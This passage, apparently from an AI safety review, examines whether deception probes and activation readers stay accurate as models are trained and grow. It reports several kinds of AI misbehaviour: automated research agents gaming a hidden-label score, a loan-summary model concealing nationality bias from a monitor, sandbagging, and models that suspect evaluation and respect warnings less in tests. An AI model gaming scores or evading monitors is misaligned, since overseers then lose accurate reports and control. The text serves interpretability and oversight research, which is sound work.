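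### Whether the probes read intent or the scenario

When researchers tell a model to lie, the label records the instruction. A probe trained on such labels could use any difference between the resulting activations and honest ones, which may include the presence of the instruction, the role the model is playing and the phrasing of its answers.

A probe that detects lies on new subjects may still be responding to the format of the lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated its lies about science and history from honest answers. But the lies on all three subjects used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. The paper recommends fitting probes on one format of deception and testing them on another.

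Some dependence on wording is easy to fix. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that ordinary deception probes broke down when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored their performance, with an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that the original data had been too narrow. But when Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for the first of their probes, its median accuracy on instructed lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Researchers can also vary style deliberately, but they might not know how a model's own reasons for lying would differ from an instruction to lie.

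The activations seem to contain something common to different deceptive situations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that ordinary probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the most weight to directions that apparently reflected superficial features of the training data. They broke the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. A model then rated each component on whether the examples at its two ends suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. They limited a new probe to the highest-rated components.

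The researchers compared this probe with an ordinary one and with one fitted directly on the new situation. Choosing the components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the directly fitted one on reports about insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. So the shared information exists, but ordinary fitting may not find it. The method also reintroduces a judge, not to grade the model's work but to recognise deception in the examples. That judge might overlook a component that is active mainly in deception it does not understand.

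Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, published in May, looked for the shared part by having models play characters. For deception they used eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and someone organising a cover-up, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and the model's default character. Each answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward information. The procedure was:

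1. Average the activations over each character's answers, which gives one vector per character.
2. Subtract the mean of all these vectors, so that only the differences between characters remain.
3. Find the principal components of the differences.
4. Describe every new answer by its position along the first three components, and fit a probe on those three numbers instead of the full activation.

The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default character was close to the honest group. The researchers then fitted probes on each of five deception datasets and tested them on the others. For most pairs, probes that used three numbers transferred better than ordinary probes, especially where the ordinary probes did badly. The three-number probes sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were fitted on, as one would expect if the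 ordinary probes used details specific to that dataset.

These results give some support to the first step of the motive argument, at least for deception. Sycophancy looked less like a single variable, because its five datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The three-number probes reduced this gap. The evidence is preliminary because the models had only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and each test set contained between 22 and 201 examples.

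Playing a spin doctor may also differ from deceiving someone for one's own reasons. A component that separates the characters could represent an evasive manner, which honest people sometimes have and good liars avoid, rather than an intent to deceive. To tell manner from intent, researchers would need models that deceive without being told to, and they have few examples they can label with confidence.

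How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues think it is plausible that detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, but that using them to justify confident claims about what a model believes is far off. A detector of general misbehaviour could be useful in an audit even if it did not read intent, because an investigator could follow up each alarm. A training penalty that treats the detector's reading as a measure of motive needs a detector that tracks motive. If the detector responds to an evasive manner instead, training may produce a model that still deceives but sounds frank.

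These studies varied the subject, the style, the situation or how the model had learned to lie, but none compared deception about work that people can judge with deception about work that they cannot. Intent could plausibly stay equally easy to read when the work gets harder, since a model does not need to do more mathematics to represent that it is hiding something. But Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on lies that anyone can understand, about a user's gender. Only one could detect the lies when the model was instructed to tell them, and it did worse when the model had learned them in training.

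## Whether a signal keeps its meaning as the model changes

A probe that reads a concept correctly today may misread it once the model has changed, as Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe did on models that had learned their lies in training. Further training can affect a signal, and so can growth in capability, because a more capable model may use different concepts, and the one a probe was built to read may no longer be among them.

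### Refitting needs labels

Training a model against a probe, or any other tool that reads its activations, can make the tool's readings inaccurate. The obvious fix is to refit the tool on the changed model's activations. Fel and colleagues found that refitted probes mostly recovered the concept, but they had labels to use for the refitting.

Researchers can reuse old labels after a model changes if the labels describe facts about the world. "Paris is in France" stays true, so a researcher can run the same labelled claims through the new model and fit a new probe. But a label such as "the model was lying here" describes the model that wrote the answer. The new model might write the same answer for a different reason, or might never write it. To fit a probe for a motive, someone therefore has to label new examples after each round of training.

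Reusing old claims to refit a probe has a drawback too. If several concepts match the claims' labels equally well, training may change which one is most prominent in the model. A probe that detected whether a claim was true before training could, after a refit on the same labels, detect whether a reviewer would accept it, and its score on the old claims would not reveal the switch.

Labelling the model's newest work can be even worse. In the example of a thousand claims, an expert had to correct only 11 labels on the easy claims before the fitting favoured truth. If the developer refits on the hard claims that the model now produces, the reviewers misjudge 300 of them, and the expert must correct at least 151 labels. The probe for "true" then matches 851 labels and its rival matches 849. As the work gets harder, each refit needs more corrections and fewer people can make them.

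In a February 2026 discussion with readers, Nanda thought that regularly retraining a probe in the middle of a large training run would be very awkward, while one commenter thought it would take a few days to implement. Nanda also wondered whether one could detect the probe's errors on activations generated during training and update it along the way. Detecting those errors seems harder than implementing the retraining, because it requires knowing the right answers.

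### Frozen readers and tools kept for testing

A probe on a frozen copy of the model never needs refitting. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, reports that the frozen probes in the company's hallucination experiment kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could also detect hallucinations when it read the trained model, even though the researchers had fitted it on the original. This is encouraging evidence that training need not change what a direction means, but confirming it still requires labels, which came from Gemini in that experiment.

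The frozen copy also does not become more capable as the trained model improves. If the trained model learns to write proofs that the frozen copy could not follow, the frozen copy's activations may contain no information about whether those proofs are valid. It then has much the same problem as a human supervisor who can no longer judge the model's work.

Nanda prefers a frozen probe to one that developers refit regularly. If the probe stays frozen, he expects researchers could probably fit another one after training to inspect the finished model. He worries that repeated refitting would eventually produce a model that no probe can read, although he also expects refitting to make the training more effective.

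A commenter objected that this does not follow. The first refit shows a developer that the model has changed how it represents the concept but that a new probe can still find it, which might suggest that the next change will be recoverable too. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the concept's readability. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter, and Nanda lists it among the questions researchers should study.

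Developers could also reserve some tools only for testing. McGrath suggests dividing the tools by how much compute they need. Training needs tools that use little compute, because they run constantly, and he mentions sparse autoencoders as a candidate. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slower methods such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. However, he acknowledges that the two sets of tools may not be independent, because the most successful tools so far all make a similar assumption about how networks represent concepts. If training broke that assumption, both sets could fail together.

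Nanda's critics consider even this too risky. One of them argued that developers who train only on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check its activations. Once they have also trained on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no check left. The same critic expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown it to be harmful, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

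Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many different things, so if linear probes stop working, more flexible probes or activation oracles may still work, and a probe for another concept might be unaffected. He also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to serve as the final test, because he knew of no lie detector he trusted. McGrath wrote that any such method would need extensive testing before anyone used it in training a frontier model.

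Using separate tools for training and testing protects the test from the pressure of training, but not from bad labels. Suppose a developer trains a model on a linear probe's output and tests it with an activation oracle, and the same reviewers supplied the labels for both tools. Both might have learned to predict whether a reviewer would accept a claim, in which case both would mark a false claim as true if reviewers accept it. To catch that error, the testing tool needs a better source of labels as well as a different design.

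A reserved test also becomes less reliable if developers keep retraining until a model passes it. Suppose each retraining produces another badly motivated model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of ten models passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer would then probably release a badly motivated model, even though no gradient ever passed through the test.

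### A reward that changes desires but not beliefs

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way to use a reading of a model's internals as a reward without directly undermining the reading. He agrees with the usual objection to training language models on such readings, but he thinks the human brain does something similar and that its design avoids the most obvious failure.

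Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel distress when they see a friend suffer, and also when they merely believe that a friend is suffering far away. In the second case they can't see or hear the friend, so whatever produces the distress must be responding to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world. He concludes that the brain reads its beliefs and uses the result as a reward.

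He explains why this works by separating beliefs from desires. A person can expect rain without wanting it. In his simplified picture, the desires assign a value to each thought or plan:

value = ⟨w, b⟩

Here b is a list of numbers that describes the plan according to the person's beliefs, and w gives how much the person wants each thing on the list. Suppose one entry of b is 1 if the plan leaves a friend suffering and 0 if it does not. A system that reads this entry and gives a negative reward might change the matching entry of w from 0 to −2, which would make such plans unattractive. Only prediction errors can change the beliefs, so the entry in b stays at 1 and the person cannot escape the negative reward by learning to represent the friend as happy.

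On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the system's beliefs already include two plans for deceiving, only one of which triggers the probe. Learning to predict the world gives the system no reason to develop the plan that avoids the probe, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make it do so more often. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could earn slightly more reward than an obvious one, and the system could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same approach in a language model, because the reward cannot directly rearrange the beliefs.

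People have a milder version of this problem. Someone upset by reports of a famine can stop reading them. Their beliefs stay accurate and their distress goes away, but the famine continues. Byrnes says that human social instincts are less dependable than they seem in theory for reasons like this, and he does not present the design as a complete solution.

It would also be difficult to build. Byrnes notes that brains store and update beliefs and desires separately, which he calls a huge difference from language models. In a language model, the same training signal can change any of the weights. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a signal can update, so that the reward would change only the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights might not exist and that creating them might make the model less capable. Another commenter doubted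 that the brain has any such mechanism for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

Byrnes doesn't specify the reader, which could be a linear probe or, in principle, a team of researchers who study each activation for a week. His proposal is about how to avoid spoiling a good reader, so developers would still have to find one and a source of labels for it. They would also have to keep it up to date, because the system's beliefs keep changing as it learns. For example, a child's idea of a friend's suffering is simpler than an adult's, and a reader fitted to the child's idea may not find the adult's.

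### Whether concepts get cleaner as models grow

The hopeful view is that different minds learn similar concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed a version of this view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. The hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be summarised like this, that people's ordinary concepts are largely such summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will find the same ones. If so, a model more capable than any person would still have concepts such as "tree", and a probe could be refitted to read them.

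If the hypothesis is true, some of the failures in earlier sections are less likely. But it does not help with the choice between "true" and "a reviewer would accept this". Reviewers' beliefs strongly affect the world, including which answers receive high grades, so a summary of those beliefs is also useful, and a capable model may well represent both concepts cleanly.

Recent studies of neurons provide some evidence about how clean a model's concepts are. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number from a token's vector, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's vector. Researchers had largely stopped labelling individual neurons because many of them responded to things that seemed unrelated. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks have more concepts than neurons and so represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons.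 Researchers built sparse autoencoders mainly to separate these concepts.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for it. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that it detects a V-shaped outline, which both of them have. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (The poles are a neuron's positive and negative activations, which he counts separately.)

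The newsletter thezvi points out that the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI interpreted in GPT-2 XL. A better comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that he went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. So most of the improvement came from looking at the same network more carefully. The remaining difference, from 70% to 90%, could mean that larger and newer models have neurons with clearer meanings. It could also come partly from counting each pole separately, since a neuron with a different job at each pole would pass.

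Experiments on image models give more direct evidence about the effect of size. Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that people could understand most of its neurons at every size. Changes to the architecture, made to help deep networks learn, affected interpretability much more. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. When he used the newer architecture with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

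*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested similar claims on a 35-billion-parameter language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description that confused "gap in an argument" with "careless writing" would probably pass the same test.

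Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

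A neuron's label might stay valid through training that makes a fitted direction inaccurate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. They also selected neurons to detect harmful text without fitting anything to labelled examples. The neurons usually did better than keyword search, but worse than classifiers trained on labels. Using neurons might therefore let a developer avoid some refitting, but detection would be less accurate and someone would still have to choose the right neurons.

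Nanda was less impressed by the essay that started the discussion. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called Cammarata's work interesting but thought it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times reports another worry, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This is a serious problem for reading motives, because if wanting to please a supervisor is a combination of hundreds of neurons, all of them could have accurate labels and the motive could still go unnoticed.

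Cammarata partly agrees. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a useful initial frame, but expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for alignment. He describes one neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. People can understand this from the description, but few would have thought to collect labelled examples of it.

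### When a concept splits

The same experiments suggest that concepts become narrower as networks grow. Cammarata found that a small image network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This split is fairly harmless because every part still belongs to the original concept, so the specific neurons can be added together to detect cars in general. A split becomes a problem when only some of the parts match what people meant by the concept.

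Peter de Blanc described a general form of this problem in 2011. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent adopts a better model that lacks those things, the goal no longer determines what the agent should do. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. One response he considered is to match the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the two behave as similarly as possible, and then carry the old values across. But the match may be poor or ambiguous, leaving the agent with several ways to continue that would lead to different actions.

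In describing the pointers problem in 2020, Wentworth argued that people care about variables in their own models of the world. Someone who wants a dog to be happy cares about the dog's happiness, not a particular arrangement of atoms. To act on this wish, an AI has to find what corresponds to that variable in its own model, and there may be no match or more than one. For example, a seventeenth-century doctor might have asked for help balancing a patient's humours. A modern AI could describe what humours were supposed to be, but nothing in its model of the body would correspond to them. It would have to infer that the doctor wanted the patient to be well.

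A probe is in the same position as the doctor's request. For example, suppose that a model writes a report on a drug trial. The report says that no patient died during the trial, which is true, but leaves out that three died in the following week. A small model might have a single variable for honesty. A larger one might represent two things separately:

- a is 1 if every statement in the report is true, and 0 otherwise.
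- b is 1 if the reader will come away with an accurate picture, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose also that the larger model represents a three times as strongly as b, so its activation is z = (3a, b). In the labelled examples, every honest report has a = b = 1 and every dishonest one has a = b = 0. The difference of means is then v = (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1). Honest examples score 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and dishonest ones score 0, so the developer sets the cutoff at 5.

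| Report | a | b | Activation | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labelled example | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | Honest |
| Dishonest labelled example | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | Dishonest |
| Trial report that omits the later deaths | 1 | 0 | (3, 0) | 9 | Honest |
| Simplified explanation that is not strictly true but gives the right idea | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | Dishonest |

The probe classifies every labelled example correctly but accepts the misleading report. If the model had represented b three times as strongly as a, the last two verdicts would have been reversed. The labels were the same in both cases, so the verdicts depended on how strongly the larger model happened to represent each concept. Training on this probe would reward reports that mislead without containing a false statement.

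This case is easy to repair because people know the difference between a false statement and a misleading one, and a few labelled examples of misleading reports would make the probe use b. People could not supply those examples if nobody had heard about the deaths, or if they had never drawn the distinction the model uses.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than people do, and it learned only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Its training included no human games, text or labels from which it could have copied our concepts. If people can still find their own concepts in the network's activations, that is evidence for natural abstractions.

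In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Tom McGrath and colleagues (2021) trained the network for a million steps and looked for human concepts along the way. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others, including king safety and piece mobility, came from the formulas that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own. They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in training, typically using 100,000 positions from human games.

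Probes could predict many of the concepts from AlphaZero's internal layers, usually more accurately than from a plain description of the board, so the network had computed something relevant. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly, and a second training run developed them in much the same way. At first, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on material (the value of the pieces on the board). King safety and mobility became important only later.

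The researchers found a close relationship between AlphaZero's knowledge and the human concepts, but the probes did not fully reproduce the concepts' values. AlphaZero might have a poor version of king safety, or it might have a better one than the formula in Stockfish 8. If its version is better, the probe's "errors" would include positions where the network assessed king safety more accurately than the label did. A score for agreement with the labels cannot show which explanation is correct.

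Refitting the probes was also unusually easy in this setting. A program can compute the label for each position from the board alone, so the researchers could fit new probes at every stage of training without asking anyone to judge the network's play. Developers who want to track a concept like "wants to help" through training have no such program. The method could also find only concepts that somebody had already written down.

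### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

To look for concepts that people did not have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of human labels. McGrath was again one of the researchers. The method had four steps:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, 75 rating points apart, and find positions where they prefer different moves. These positions are likely to need something that the network learned late.
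2. Run the search on each position. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected, and find a vector that scores the chosen line higher at each step, using as few of the activation's numbers as possible. The vector is a candidate for the concept behind the choice.
3. Test whether the concept can be taught. Pick example positions that fit the vector, train an earlier version of AlphaZero on the moves that the final version plays there, and see whether it improves on new examples.
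4. Test whether the concept is new. Compare how well the vector can be rebuilt from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from directions found in human games, and keep it only if AlphaZero's games always do better.

The researchers first tested the reliability of vectors of this kind on known concepts. At the layer they used most, vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied 99% of the comparisons on new positions, compared with 92% for a set of strategic themes and only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. For the pieces, as few as ten examples were often enough. That would help a developer with few reliable labels, but the presence of a rook is a very simple concept.

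There were also signs that AlphaZero's games contained something human games did not. The researchers took 17,184 positions from each and counted how many independent directions each set covered, both as raw board positions and as activations at the layer just mentioned. The board positions were almost equally varied, with 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for people. The activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, about 5% fewer.

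The teaching step removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. Many of the discarded vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so people may be able to understand more than 17 in 1,000 of AlphaZero's concepts. The remaining concepts may not be typical, because the search could find only concepts that lie along a single direction, and the researchers deliberately kept the ones that were easy to pass on.

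The teaching step also illustrates the weakness of a frozen copy. For the student, the researchers chose the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the best moves for a concept. They had selected these positions to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure agreement in ordinary play. But it shows that a saved copy can be unreliable in the cases where the newer version has learned something. After 50 passes through a small set of the right examples, though, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of training by self-play.

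In the last test, four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried again on new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row so that it could regroup its pieces on the other side, and the researchers say this was the only plan that kept its advantage.

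The study tested only four players, and practice with this sort of puzzle may account for part of their improvement. Still, it suggests that supervisors can learn at least some of a more capable model's concepts. People who have learned a new concept can label new examples of it, and developers can use those labels to refit a probe. Learning such concepts may require exceptional people, though. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because their understanding was most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero's for them to learn from it.

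The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's choices. This is worth learning in chess because the game has a winner and AlphaZero's choices win. A supervisor could similarly learn to predict which hospital plan a model would prefer, and could label new plans accurately by that standard. But the labels would record the model's preferences, and the supervisor would have no final result like checkmate to show whether the model's plans were good for patients.

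## How groundedness could be tested

The direct way to test a signal is to compare its readings with the truth. But this is impossible on work that nobody can judge, which is where the signal matters most and where it can fail without anyone noticing.

Researchers have several substitutes for the missing labels. They can make a supervisor artificially weak and hold back the right answers, compare signals fitted on different data, follow results across models of different sizes, or wait for questions to be settled. All of these are harder to use for signals meant to detect motives, because even the easy examples are hard to label with confidence.

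### A weak supervisor with the truth held back

In this kind of test the researchers have the answers, but the method is not allowed to use them. The weak-to-strong experiments worked this way, and Canavan and colleagues spelled out the rules for their own version. Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easier one, and a language model with no post-training. It could not use the share of hard claims that were true, or information about which distracting features the data contained. The researchers used the answers for scoring and for fitting comparison probes, which show how well a method could have done with proper supervision. They also used them to choose the probes' layer and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", so they did not withhold the answers completely.

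A good score shows that a signal can be right where its supervisor is wrong, at least for that supervisor. It is weaker evidence about human supervisors, whose mistakes may be easier to copy. The truth also has to stay hidden from whoever chooses the method, which is difficult in practice.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tried to automate research on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on training a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The model's main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

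The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score. Some worked out labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. One agent repeatedly trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. On mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On coding problems, they wrote and ran tests, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

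Choosing the highest-scoring of many methods can inflate its score even without cheating. Suppose researchers test 100 methods on 500 claims, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so if the chance errors are independent, the best method will typically appear to be about 75% accurate. Testing that method on fresh claims removes this error but may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work on the fresh claims. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on their separate test sets, which were meant to be different enough to catch this.

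They therefore tried the agents' ideas on other tasks and on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The best method from the chat task also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. On Sonnet 4, they used one of the other leading methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. In Anthropic's production training system, this method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge, because they only had it choose between two answers with a single token and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

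One method's failure on one larger model is weak evidence about the other methods, including the one that reached 0.97. But the 0.97 came from a search guided by the true answers, which a developer would not have for work that nobody can judge. For a weak-supervisor test to be good evidence that a probe is grounded, researchers should choose the probe's layer, its cutoff and which end of its scale means "true" before they see any scores, and then score it once.

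### Agreement between instruments

Comparing two signals is one of the few ways a developer can detect that a signal is inaccurate on claims nobody can check. If two probes disagree on a yes-or-no claim, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of the hard claims, at least one of the probes is wrong on at least 10% of them.

Agreement is much harder to interpret. Suppose each probe is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. Suppose instead that both probes track what a reviewer would accept, and that reviewers misjudge 30% of the hard claims. The probes then agree on every hard claim but are right on only 70% of them, so this pair agrees more often than the first even though it is less accurate.

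The value of agreement between the probes therefore depends on whether their mistakes have a common cause. Fitting the probes on different subjects, with labels from different people, removes some common causes. This does not help if the same misleading feature is prominent in the network whatever data the researchers use. In preliminary experiments, Canavan and colleagues added labelled claims from more subjects to the training data for their easy-to-hard probe, which they had fitted on comparisons of numbers. The probe did about as well as before on the mathematics problems with added distractions.

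Agreement can still be useful for choosing training data. One of the automated researchers' methods fitted a contrast-consistent probe to the strong model and compared the probe's predictions with the weak supervisor's labels. The method weighted each example by the more confident of the two when they agreed, and gave it almost no weight when they disagreed. The full method recovered 0.93 of the gap, but it also averaged 16 trained models and included a further round of optimization, so the comparison may not account for most of the gain.

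### Model size and questions settled later

Measuring a signal on a series of models can show whether a problem is getting better or worse. A steady improvement, like the one Burns and colleagues saw in larger students, is more encouraging than a good result from a single model. But to rely on that trend for a model that no person can supervise, a developer has to assume that it continues past the last model anyone could check. Wen and colleagues warn that methods discovered on small models may not carry over to large ones, and that the reverse can happen too.

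A developer can avoid this extrapolation by recording the signal's outputs on questions that are still open, such as whether a drug will work or a conjecture is true, and scoring them once the answers are known. Unlike tests with a simulated weak supervisor, this one uses cases that the supervisor really could not judge. The model must also have finished training before the answers appeared, because otherwise it might have memorized them.

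The main drawback is delay, since the developer may replace the model before enough answers arrive. The settled questions could also be easier than those that remain open. How they are settled also matters, because a trial result or a formal proof depends much less on opinion than an expert panel's verdict does.

### Why clear examples of deception are hard to obtain

An event can show whether a model's claim was true, but it seldom shows why the model made it. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategically deceptive or not, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and explanations simpler than deception often fit the same output.

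Behaviour that looks like planned deception may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model could have planned this, or training could have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries of those applicants.

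A model may also be playing a role. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent at a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, and described its own posture between the lines of dialogue. MASK would count this as dishonest, although an actor who delivers such a line is not deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often suggested an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts taken from real applications.

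The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be training a probe to detect a sincere mistake.

These ambiguities are worse for language models than for animals. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, and then we can often infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals. In ordinary conversation it also only produces text, so we can't observe it acting on a belief that it denies holding.

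Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers can use a model's written reasoning as the label when it states a plan to deceive. These labels are usually unambiguous, but they mark any unspoken deception as honest, so the data cannot show whether a detector responds to deception in general or only to deception the model puts into words. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, as Cooney and colleagues did, but then have to check that the model really holds it. Finally, they can study agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. But deception in real use has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically at all.

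Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a probe fitted on staged lies would work on strategic ones, though they do not claim that it would fail. The lack of a test matters even if the probe works, because a developer would need evidence that it does before delaying a release based on its readings.

### When the model suspects a test

Another weakness of staged examples is that models may suspect they are being tested, and this problem grows as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 spent 96% of episodes considering, at some point, whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may not have believed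 that it was, but considering the possibility is enough to leave a trace in the activations that a probe could learn.

Suppose a developer fits a deception probe on staged lies and ordinary honest conversations, and that thoughts of a test occur in 96% of the lies and 10% of the conversations. A probe that responded only to those thoughts would have a balanced accuracy of

(0.96 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.93

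A probe that detected only whether the model suspected a test would look like an excellent deception detector, but it would miss every lie the model told without that suspicion. Staging the honest examples as well as the lies would remove this shortcut. But all the examples would then come from a model that often suspects a test, so the probe's cutoff and false-alarm rate might still be wrong in ordinary use.

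A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also change what a label means. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect the opposite.

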